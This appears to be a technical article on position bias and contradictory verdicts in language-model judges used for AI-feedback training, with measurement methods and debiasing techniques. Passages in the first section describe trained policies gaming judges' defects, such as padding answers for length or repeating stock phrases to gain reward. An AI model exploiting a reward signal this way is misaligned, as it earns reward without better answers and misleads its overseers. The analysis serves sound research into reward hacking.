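# Position bias and contradictory verdicts in AI feedback, and how trained policies exploit them

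## How AI feedback trains a model, and where answer order enters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on another language model's judgments instead of people's. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In RLAIF, a model does the marking. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. In the paper's tests, human raters preferred summaries from an RLAIF-trained model to those from a baseline trained with neither method 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF. They showed no preference between RLAIF and RLHF summaries in direct comparisons.

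The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that a language model's action is choosing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy produces answers, and the judge is the language model that compares or scores them. Many pipelines add a reward model, which learns from a set of verdicts to score any single answer.

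A judge can work pointwise, scoring one answer alone, or pairwise, comparing two answers in one prompt. A pairwise prompt has to put one answer in the first slot and the other in the second. A judge that tends to favour an answer because of its slot has a position bias. If the judge picks a different winner when the two answers swap slots, the pair counts as a flip.

The name RLAIF and the basic method date from 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but took all their harmlessness labels from a model. This judge model received a conversation, one of 16 written principles (for example, to choose the less harmful response) and two candidate answers marked (A) and (B). The researchers used the probability it assigned to each letter as the label, so a pair could be recorded as 70 to 30 rather than as a win for one answer.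 They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

### Three routes from verdict to training

The route that Bai and colleagues took runs through a reward model. Fitting one requires a rule that connects scores to verdicts, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score s and sets

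P(A beats B) = logistic(s_A − s_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The formula also puts all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent a preference cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

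*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises −log logistic(r_preferred − r_rejected), averaged over the labelled pairs, which pushes the score of each preferred answer above that of the rejected one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its answers earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is important because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training pairs. The finished reward model scores one answer at a time, so any position bias that affects it must have come from the labels.

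Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same paper introduced, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the policy's implied ranking of the two contradicts the label.

In the remaining method, the judge supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues built a pointwise version. They prompted a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, averaged the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained using a reward model and a judge of the same size. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model becomes outdated because its training pairs come from the early policy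 and the later policy writes differently, whereas a live judge needs no such training. But without a fixed dataset of verdicts, nobody can inspect or correct them before they affect the policy. A pairwise judge can also supply the reward, in which case answer order can affect the reward directly.

A common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer i receives a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes its advantage as (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if four answers have rewards of 3, 5, 5 and 7, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are −1.41,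 0, 0 and 1.41. Older methods train an additional network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean, which takes less computation. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) credits GRPO's popularity to this efficiency and to the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If a judge's bias adds 2 points to every answer in the group, the advantages stay the same, but a bias that adds 2 points only to the longer answers changes the advantages and therefore the update. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a group of almost equally good answers produces advantages as large as a group with real differences, so small judge errors have the most effect when the answers are close in quality.

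### The first measurements of slot preference

Lee and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2023, also tested whether answer order affected their AI judges. They showed each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. Of three PaLM 2 models from Google, the largest did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time, respectively. To counter this bias in their training labels, the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders.

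Lee and colleagues hypothesise that position bias fades as models become more capable, but three models from one family on one task are weak evidence. Later, *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed verdicts from 18 judges and found that one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. Although this model has 70 billion parameters, its verdicts in this test carried almost no information about the answers. The three judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) may be more typical. They picked the first answer 61% to 66% of the time.

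### A simple model of a biased judge

One extra number in the Bradley–Terry formula is enough to describe such a judge. Let d be the quality of the first-placed answer minus the quality of the second-placed one, as the judge perceives it, and let b be the slot bias. Then

P(first-placed answer wins) = logistic(d + b).

A positive b favours the first slot, a negative b favours the second, and b = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits the term to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and explains it as home advantage in sport, where the home team gets a fixed boost whoever it plays. Fathullah and Gales (2025) apply the term to language-model judges in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) give each judge its own b in *DIAL*,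 a study that put every pair to 21 judges in both orders.

Suppose the answers are equally good, so d = 0, and b = 1. The first-placed answer wins with probability logistic(1), about 73%, where a fair judge would give it 50%. If the answers differ in quality, the same bias has these effects:

| Lead of the better answer | Fair judge picks it | Biased judge (b = 1), better answer first | Biased judge (b = 1), better answer second |
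|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie; figures for either answer) | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 95% |

When the better answer comes second, a lead of 1 disappears, while a lead of 4 is hardly affected. Position bias is therefore mostly a problem for close pairs, and the harm from a given b depends on how close the pairs in a dataset are. If a judge always names the more probable winner, swapping the answers changes its verdict on exactly those pairs where the quality gap is smaller than the bias.

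The formula also converts published percentages into values of b. If all pairs were ties, picking the first answer 61% to 66% of the time would correspond to b between about 0.45 and 0.66. Real pairs include clear wins, where answer order rarely changes the verdict, so the true values must be somewhat higher. By the same reasoning, the judge that picks the first answer more than 99% of the time has a b of at least 4.6, more than enough to overturn the largest quality gap in the table.

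Treating b as a constant for each judge is a questionable simplification. Cai and colleagues note earlier findings that order sensitivity varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a single b is best read as an average over the pairs tested.

### Random and systematic error

Judges make both random and systematic errors. Random errors vary from call to call, so a judge may give a different verdict when asked the same question again, because language models usually sample their output. Systematic errors recur in the same direction. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, since independent mistakes partly cancel, but it does not reduce systematic errors, which a reward model learns more precisely with more data.

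A flip can come from slot bias or from random choice. A judge with no slot bias that decides ties by tossing a coin on each call flips on half of them, and its flips divide evenly between choosing the first slot twice and choosing the second slot twice. With b = 1, the judge chooses the first slot twice on 53% of ties and the second slot twice on 7%, so it flips on 61% (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). The bias raises the flip rate only from 50% to 61%, but it changes the split from even to more than seven to one. The direction of the flips therefore separates the two kinds of error far better than their number does. This is why the figures from Lee and colleagues, 91% to 99% on one side, point to a real slot preference rather than an indecisive judge.

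Systematic errors also differ in whether the policy can trigger them, which matters for training. The standard example of an error it can trigger is a judge's bias towards length. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 with human choices between pairs of conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had preferred the longer text, but its agreement was low when they had preferred the shorter one, because it still tended to pick the longer. A policy trained with such a judge can gain reward by writing longer answers. Stock phrases are another example. Bai and colleagues found that policies they had trained for too long answered many hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A policy exploits a judge when it gains reward from the judge's defect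 without giving better answers.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models position bias separately from biases toward features of the text. In its model of the judge, each answer has a true quality plus a bonus for features such as length, and position bias is a separate constant. An auditor can estimate that constant from verdicts alone by swapping the answers, without knowing which one is truly better. But verdicts alone give only the sum of quality and bonus, so measuring the biases that a policy can exploit through its text requires outside evidence.

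A policy writes its answer but does not normally choose its slot. Under the simple model, it cannot profit from position bias when a coin toss assigns the slots. Its chance of winning is the average of logistic(d + b) and logistic(d − b), which is 50% for a tie whatever b is and rises only when d rises. The bias only makes the reward less sensitive to quality.

That result depends on two assumptions, and a training pipeline can break either. The first is that slots are independent of the answers. If a script always puts the newer model's answer first and b = 1, that answer wins 73% of ties, and a Bradley–Terry reward model that can detect the newer model's style will add a full point to the score for it. The policy can then gain that point by writing in the same style. The second assumption is that b stays constant. If some ways of writing increase a judge's position bias, a policy could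 in principle learn to write that way, although it would gain only if the added bias helped it more often than it hurt it.

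## Measuring a judge's order dependence and contradictions

To measure a judge's slot preference, an auditor needs a set of answer pairs, the exact prompt that training will use, and at least two calls per pair. The pairs should come from the policy that the judge will train, because pairs from a public benchmark may be easier to judge.

### The swap test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put answer A in the first slot and answer B in the second, and record the judge's choice.
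2. Swap the answers, change nothing else, and record the choice again.
3. Sort the pairs into consistent ones, where the judge names the same answer both times, and flips. For each flip, note which slot the judge picked.
4. Repeat some of the calls several times in the same order, with the sampling settings that training will use.

Without the fourth step, an auditor can't tell whether a flipped verdict came from the order of the responses or from sampling. If the prompt allows ties, the judge will call some pairs a tie in one order and a win in the other, and the auditor needs to count these separately.

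Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, in over 150,000 evaluations that cost about $3,000. They summarise the results with three measures. Repetition stability is the share of repeated calls that gave the most common verdict on a prompt, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge names the same winner in both orders. Preference fairness measures which slot the flips favour, from −1 (the judge picks the first slot in both orders for every pair) through 0 (no net preference) to +1 (it picks the second slot in both orders for every pair).

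The published formula for preference fairness multiplies the count of flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips, takes the difference and rescales it. The shares cancel, and what remains is simple:

preference fairness = (flips to the second slot − flips to the first slot) / all pairs.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and is consistent on 70, picks the first slot twice on 22, and picks the second slot twice on 8. Its position consistency is 70% and its preference fairness is (8 − 22) / 100 = −0.14. Each consistent pair gives one win to each slot, so the first slot wins 70 + 44 = 114 of the 200 calls, or 57%. These even splits pull this rate toward 50%, so the bias looks mild even though the judge flips on 30% of pairs.

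The counts also give the slot bias b from the earlier formula. In that model, the judge picks the first slot twice with probability logistic(d + b) × logistic(b − d), and the second slot twice with probability logistic(−d − b) × logistic(d − b). Dividing one by the other leaves e^(2b), because the quality gap d cancels. So

b = ½ ln(flips to the first slot / flips to the second slot) = ½ ln(22 / 8) ≈ 0.51.

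Treating every pair as a tie and converting the 57% directly would give a b of only 0.28. The ratio of flips avoids that underestimate because it doesn't depend on how many pairs were close. It gives a b of about 1.4 for the largest PaLM 2 judge and about −2.3 for the smallest, using the flips Lee and colleagues counted. This method assumes that b is the same for every pair and that the two calls are independent.

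About 100 pairs is the minimum for detecting a bias of this size. If the judge had no slot preference, 30 flips would still split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8 about 1.6% of the time. The consistency figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

### Separating chance from order

Shi and colleagues treat repetition stability above 0.85 as a sign that a judge's position bias is not random variation. That threshold is closer to chance than it looks. They repeated each call three times, and with two options at least two of the three verdicts must agree, so a judge that picks at random scores 0.75 on average.

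A better use of stability is to calculate how many flips chance alone would produce. Let q be the probability that a call returns the judge's less common verdict on a prompt. Two calls then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and stability over three calls averages 1 − q(1 − q). A judge with no slot effect should therefore flip on 2 × (1 − stability) of pairs.

The table applies this to five of the judges, which had to pick a winner on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chat models. The consistency column is from Shi and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their published averages.

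| Judge | Consistent | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Flips expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 18% | 6% | about 0% |
| o1-mini | 76% | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 4% | 26% | 10% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same consistency, but their flips have different causes. GPT-4o gave nearly identical verdicts when asked the same thing again, so practically all of its flips come from the order. Chance could account for most of o1-mini's flips, so making more calls would reduce them but would have almost no effect on GPT-4o's. The figures in the last column are rough because the repeats covered only 96 of the pairs, but the gap between these two judges is large.

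A preference fairness score near zero can hide order effects, as GPT-4's score of 0.02 does. Chance explains only about 6 of its 18 points of flips, so the order must be pushing some verdicts towards the first slot and others towards the second. A single constant b can't describe such a judge. The opposing effects largely cancel when averaged over a mixed set of prompts, but they may reappear on any one kind of prompt.

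The direction of the bias does change with the material. From MT-Bench to DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, GPT-4's fairness score moved from 0.02 to −0.13, a preference for the first slot, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's moved from 0.01 to 0.22, a preference for the second. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of MT-Bench pairs but only 23% of DevBench pairs, and nearly all of its DevBench flips went to the second slot. DevBench allowed ties, so the two sets differ in more than their subject, but an auditor can't assume that a figure measured on one task holds for another.

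These are all older models, so the pattern matters more now than the exact percentages. The experiment also makes the judges look more consistent than they would be in training. Every MT-Bench pair compared one of 30 models with the same fairly weak baseline, Vicuna-13B, so many pairs had an obvious winner. On more than half of the pairs, over 80% of the judges agreed. In reinforcement learning, both answers usually come from the same policy and are much closer in quality.

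Shi and colleagues report that consistency rises with the quality gap between the answers, as the simple model predicts. Part of that result follows from their method, which measures the gap by how far a model's win rate is from 50% and counts every flip as half a win. If the verdicts on a model's pairs mostly flip, its win rate will be near 50% whatever its quality, so low consistency itself produces a small measured gap. Answer length was only very weakly related to consistency.

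The rate of failed calls is the first thing to check in these data. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a consistency of 92% on DevBench, but 96% of its calls there produced no usable verdict. When judges chose the best of three answers in one prompt, consistency across orderings fell from 82% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### How a slot preference can pass for accuracy

Many auditors report a single accuracy figure from a benchmark with known preferred answers. That figure depends on where the benchmark puts the preferred answer. If the earlier judge with 70 consistent pairs is right on 60 of them, it scores 82% when the preferred answer always comes first, because it also gets credit for the 22 pairs where it picks the first slot in both orders. When the preferred answer always comes second, it gets credit for the other 8 pairs instead and scores 68%.

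The judge's accuracy averages 75% over the two orders, but the judge is right in both orders on only 60% of pairs. On a benchmark that always lists the preferred answer first, its accuracy would be 82%. The 14-point difference in accuracy between the two orders equals the absolute value of the preference fairness score. An auditor with labelled pairs can therefore measure the slot preference directly from accuracy, if the evaluation reports each order separately.

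Averaging over the orders removes the inflation but hides the cause of a low score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions. RRM-7B, a judge trained to reason before deciding, scored 51.0% overall. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, another reasoning judge, scored 55.2% and 51.0%.

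A judge that scores 51% could be guessing on every pair. It could equally be picking the same slot almost every time, which would make it right on nearly every pair when the better answer is in that slot and on almost none when the order is swapped. A less extreme case, and a more useful one to find, is a judge that can tell the answers apart when the gap is large but otherwise picks by slot. Averaging both orders would recover real information from that judge but none from a guesser.

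The same paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, writes criteria before comparing the answers and scored 70.8%. Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers while training it and report that this greatly reduced position bias. Its lead could therefore come partly from handling order better and partly from better criteria, and an overall score can't separate the two effects.

### Counting preference cycles

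A judge can pick the same winner in both orders for every pair and still produce verdicts that no ranking can satisfy. To find these contradictions, an auditor can have the judge compare every pair among several answers to one prompt, then draw an arrow from each winner to its loser. If a path along the arrows leads from an answer back to itself, the group contains a preference cycle. Four answers make six pairs, which require twelve calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

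*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the cycle incidence rate as the share of groups with at least one cycle, with no arrow drawn for a tie. The paper reports this rate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives one preferred and three rejected answers per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of groups and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%, so the problem persists in much newer judges than those in the swap tests above.

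A cycle rate has to be reported with the number of answers in each group, because larger groups have more chances to produce a cycle. Four answers contain four sets of three that could form one, and the number of sets grows quickly as answers are added. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a judge with a 10% random error rate produced a cycle in 94.7% of groups of 8 to 12 answers. A cycle rate that rises with group size therefore doesn't show that the judge has become worse.

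The wording of the prompt also affects the cycle rate. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with two prompts that had the same criteria but opposite advice about ties. With instructions to pick a clear winner wherever possible, the judge produced cycles in 5.7% of groups and had an accuracy of 82.0%. With instructions to declare a tie whenever in doubt, it produced cycles in 2.3% of groups and its accuracy was 76.8%. Ties leave fewer strict preferences that could form a cycle, so a judge can lower its cycle rate just by declaring more of them.

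### Position bias as a source of contradictions

Slot preference can create cycles on its own. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot and compares three equally good answers, A, B and C. If a coin toss assigns the slots for each pair, the three winners are random and form a cycle a quarter of the time. If the pipeline always lists A before B and both before C, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent but meaningless ranking. A low cycle rate is therefore no evidence against position bias unless the auditor knows how the pipeline assigned the slots. Liu and colleagues do not specify how slots were assigned in their measurements.

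*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the contradiction comes from order. The researchers tested two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chat models by their win rate against a baseline. For each instruction, the judge compared the answers of three models. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders, with two calls per order, and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

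GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and the rate was highest when all three were similar. The preferences of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, were intransitive on about 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it compared. GPT-3.5-Turbo also changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions when the answers swapped places.

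GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity is strongly linked to position bias. On 217 instructions, its three preferences among the three closest models all stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and only 1 of those instructions was non-transitive. The other 67 non-transitive cases all involved at least one order-dependent preference. This doesn't prove that order causes the contradictions, because answers of similar quality would produce both order dependence and non-transitivity. There is better evidence from Xu and colleagues, who found that GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases fell by 17% to 44% when they averaged over both orders instead of assigning one at random.

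Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and that judges also have inconsistent criteria, as in rock-paper-scissors. The first claim seems right, since averaging removed less than half of the cases. The evidence for the second is weaker. A single case out of 217 can't establish that a judge has cyclic criteria, and even the prompt with the most such cases had only 10 among 181 order-consistent instructions.

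Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict (chain-of-thought prompting) reduced order dependence but increased contradictions. The number of fully order-consistent instructions rose from 217 to 301, while non-transitive cases rose from 68 to 153. All but one of the 153 were on instructions where order still affected the verdict.

Xu and colleagues do not test why this happens. One possible explanation is that written reasoning makes the final verdict nearly certain, so a pair whose verdict flips with the order averages almost exactly 0.5 and becomes a tie. Under their definition, a tie next to two clear preferences often counts as a transitivity violation. The new prompt improved order consistency but worsened transitivity, so an auditor who measured only one would have missed the change in the other.

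The violations also may not show up in overall rankings. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the average win rates when they used both orders and repeated calls. With one random order and one call, a cycle appeared among three of the models. Even with both orders and repeated calls, the sizes of the win rates could be inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated itself level with GPT-4o and gave GPT-4o a 68% win rate over Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the judge gave itself a 72% win rate.

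### Why the two papers disagree about ties

Xu and colleagues found that letting the judge declare ties increased non-transitivity, while Liu and colleagues found fewer cycles with a prompt that encouraged ties. The results differ mainly because the two groups counted different things.

If a judge compares A, B and C in pairs and can return a win, loss or tie for each pair, there are 27 possible combinations of verdicts. Thirteen are valid rankings, some with tied places. The other 14 violate transitivity in the broad sense that Xu and colleagues use, but only 2 of them are cycles. The remaining 12 all involve a tie. For example, a judge may call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C. Xu and colleagues count this as a violation, but Liu and colleagues don't count it as a cycle because they draw no arrows for ties.

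That example may not be a defect. A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with each difference too small for the judge to detect but their sum just large enough. The verdicts are then coarse but not contradictory. A reward model can fit them by placing the three scores close together, whereas no set of scores can fit a real cycle.

Xu and colleagues' results depend on how they define a tie. When they did not treat near-even preferences as ties, adding a tie option to the chain-of-thought prompt raised non-transitive cases from 47 to 92. When they did, the count fell slightly, from 153 to 144, presumably because many of the new ties had already been counted as near-even. Their general claim that ties increase non-transitivity therefore holds only for the first count. It makes sense for an auditor to report cycles, tie violations and the share of ties separately.

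### What a cycle rate reveals about random error

Liu and colleagues regard cycles mainly as a symptom of random error, and on that basis they remove contradictory verdicts from rewards. If they are right, the cycle rate should also indicate how much random error a judge makes. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, assumes that the answers have a true ranking, that there are no ties, and that each verdict is wrong independently with the same probability e.

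Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C. The judge produces one cycle if it makes a mistake only on the pair A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)². It produces the opposite cycle if it makes mistakes only on the other two pairs, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is e(1 − e).

With four answers there are 24 possible rankings. Adding up the probability that the six verdicts match one of them, and subtracting from 1, gives

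P(cycle) = 3x − 2x², where x = e(1 − e).

| Random error per verdict | Cycle rate, three answers | Cycle rate, four answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| 15% | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| 50% (pure guessing) | 25.0% | 62.5% |

The 5% to 9% range that Liu and colleagues report for current judges corresponds to random errors on only about 2% to 3% of verdicts. The formula gives 1.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

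Judges are wrong far more often than their rate of cycles suggests. With the main prompt in the paper, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 85.7%, so it missed the preferred answer 14.3% of the time. If those misses were independent random errors, about 34% of its groups would contain a cycle. The measured rate was 6.7%, which corresponds to a random error rate of 2.3%. By this estimate, roughly five in six of its misses are systematic, meaning the judge ranks the answers consistently but wrongly, for instance because it prefers a longer or more confident answer each time.

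That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, including how ties are counted. About 8% of comparisons in the study were ties. The algorithm Liu and colleagues print counts a tie as a miss, but a figure caption describes accuracy as excluding ties. If ties made up 8 of the 14.3 points, outright wrong verdicts would fall to 6.3 points. Correcting the cycle rate for the missing arrows would put random errors at a little under 3 of those points, leaving systematic errors with a narrow majority.

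The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful, since judges make most of their random errors on close pairs. A single error that reverses two neighbours in a ranking never creates a cycle, because the result is just a different ranking. If random errors occurred only between neighbours, the error rate on those pairs would have to be about 19% to produce cycles in 6.7% of groups. The accuracy figure covers only the three pairs that include the preferred answer, and just one of those is a pair of neighbours, so such errors would explain about 6 of the 14.3 points. Either this or the tie problem alone leaves at least half the errors systematic, but together they could account for nearly all of them.

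Cycles can also have causes other than chance. Xu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, and still found violations after averaging over orders. If some of Qwen3-32B's cycles are not due to chance, the 2.3% estimate of its random error rate is too high.

Repeating the calls usually shows what caused a cycle more directly than any formula. For each group that contained a cycle, an auditor can give the judge the same six pairs again, in the same slots. Cycles caused by sampling will mostly disappear or move to other answers. Cycles that recur among the same answers come from the judge's slot preference or its criteria, and the auditor can tell which by swapping the slots.

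## Reducing order dependence before training

A pipeline that collects verdicts can deal with answer order in five ways without changing the judge. It can show every pair once, in either a fixed or a random order. It can also show every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and then average the two results, count verdicts that flip as ties, or discard them. A more expensive alternative is to train the judge so that order matters less.

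### How a fixed order creates a false preference

A fixed order is harmful when the slot is linked to something a reward model can detect in the text, as in the earlier example where a script always lists the newer model's answer first. With b = 1, that model's style gets a false one-point advantage.

Even if the newer model comes first in only 80% of pairs, it wins 64% of ties and still has a false lead of about 0.57. Longer answers also gain a false lead if a script lists them first.

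If the newer model's response always appears in the same slot, no later analysis of the labels can separate the model's quality from the effect of its slot, because every verdict depends on the sum of the quality difference d and the position bias b. Rerunning a sample of the pairs in the opposite order makes it possible to estimate b from the verdicts that flip.

Randomizing the order of the two answers keeps position bias from consistently favoring one of them. The bias then mostly adds noise, but the labels understate real differences in quality. With a position bias of b = 1, an answer with a quality lead of 1 wins 69% of the time on average, while an unbiased judge would pick it 73% of the time.

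A pipeline that records which answer was in which slot can also correct this. The reward model can learn b during training by predicting each verdict with logistic(s_first − s_second + b). The pipeline then drops b when it scores answers. This needs no extra calls, but it works only if b is roughly the same for all pairs.

### Averaging, ties and discarded flips

Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on probabilities averaged over both orders, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other. On average, this gives the same label as judging each pair in a random order (69% in the example above), because both methods weight the two orders equally. Averaging reduces the noise but still understates real differences.

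Averaging log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), would fix that under the simple model. The log-odds for the better answer are d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so their mean is exactly d. The choice of average matters most when the judge is strongly biased. With d = 1 and b = 3, the judge gives the better answer a 98% chance in one order and 12% in the other. The mean probability is 55%, but the mean log-odds correspond to 73%, which is the probability an unbiased judge would give. However, a judge that reasons in writing often puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, which makes its log-odds extreme and unreliable.

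If the judge returns only a verdict, the pipeline can count a pair as a tie when the verdict flips after the responses are swapped. The reward model's target for that pair is then 50%, which pulls the two scores together. On average, this gives the same label as judging each pair once in a random order. Ties don't suit standard DPO, which needs a winner and a loser for every pair.

Two calls to the judge can cover one pair in both orders or two different pairs in random order, and the better choice depends on the judge's position bias, b. For ties, covering both orders gives an average label with 21% less variance than covering two pairs if b = 1 and 82% less if b = 3, but no less if b = 0. New pairs add variety, so they are the better use of calls when the bias is weak, while covering both orders is better when it is strong.

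Discarding flips cancels the bias but doubles the gap implied by the surviving labels. A pair survives if the same answer wins in both orders. The better answer does so with probability logistic(d + b) × logistic(d − b), and the worse one with probability logistic(−d − b) × logistic(b − d). Their ratio is e^(2d), so the better answer wins a surviving pair with probability logistic(2d). The table shows this for b = 1.

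| Lead of the better answer | Fair judge picks it | Random order, averaging or ties | Pairs that flip | Better answer wins after discarding flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 29% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 5% | over 99.9% |

A reward model trained on the surviving pairs would rank answers correctly but exaggerate every difference. With a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. GRPO avoids this problem because it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

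The loss of close pairs is harder to repair. With b = 1, discarding flips removes 61% of ties but only 5% of pairs with a lead of 4. The reward model then trains mostly on easy comparisons, although two answers from the same policy are often close in quality.

The flips can still be useful if people label them. Suppose that quality and length each shift the judge's perceived gap by 1, and that the longer answer is better in half the pairs. When the longer answer is better, the perceived gap is 2 and 29% of pairs flip. When the shorter answer is better, the two effects cancel and 61% flip. The shorter answer is therefore better in about two-thirds of the flips. Human labels on those pairs would do the most to correct the judge's preference for length.

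### Training a judge on both orders

Researchers train a judge on pairs of answers for which they already know the better one. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict is right. To reduce position bias, researchers can put the better answer first in half of the pairs, but the trained judge may still favor one position.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba ran into this problem when they built a judge of creative writing for *Writing-Zero*. They took 1,000 pairs with known preferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each pair in both orders. Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. Each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 1,000 examples with the better answer first in exactly half. After fine-tuning on these examples, their Qwen3-32B model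 favoured the second answer.

Reinforcement learning largely corrected this. The share of verdicts for the first answer moved towards 50%, but it kept fluctuating from batch to batch. To reduce the fluctuations, Jia and colleagues reweighted the advantages of correct verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first answer, correct verdicts for the first answer get a weight of 40/50 = 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second get 60/50 = 1.2. The reweighting visibly reduced the fluctuations.

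A steady 50% is a weak test, though, because a judge that guesses at random would also pass it. Some fluctuation is normal. If a batch holds 128 pairs with the better answer in a random slot, the percentage of pairs in which even a perfect judge picks the first answer will have a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The finished judge was right on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in the team's two writing benchmarks, which was better than Claude's 53.0% and 46.8% but not far above guessing.

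### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Training can use the reward to link a judge's verdicts on the two orders of a pair, which balancing the answers' positions alone does not do. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta put both orders of each pair in the same batch. In one version, they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders. They trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, most of which set a good answer against an answer to a distorted version of the instruction.

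They tested the judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with known correct answers. The main measure was consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on one random order per pair reached 38.3%. Training on both orders raised this to only 39.1%. Adding the consistency reward raised it to 43.9% and cut flips from 36.8% to 28.7%.

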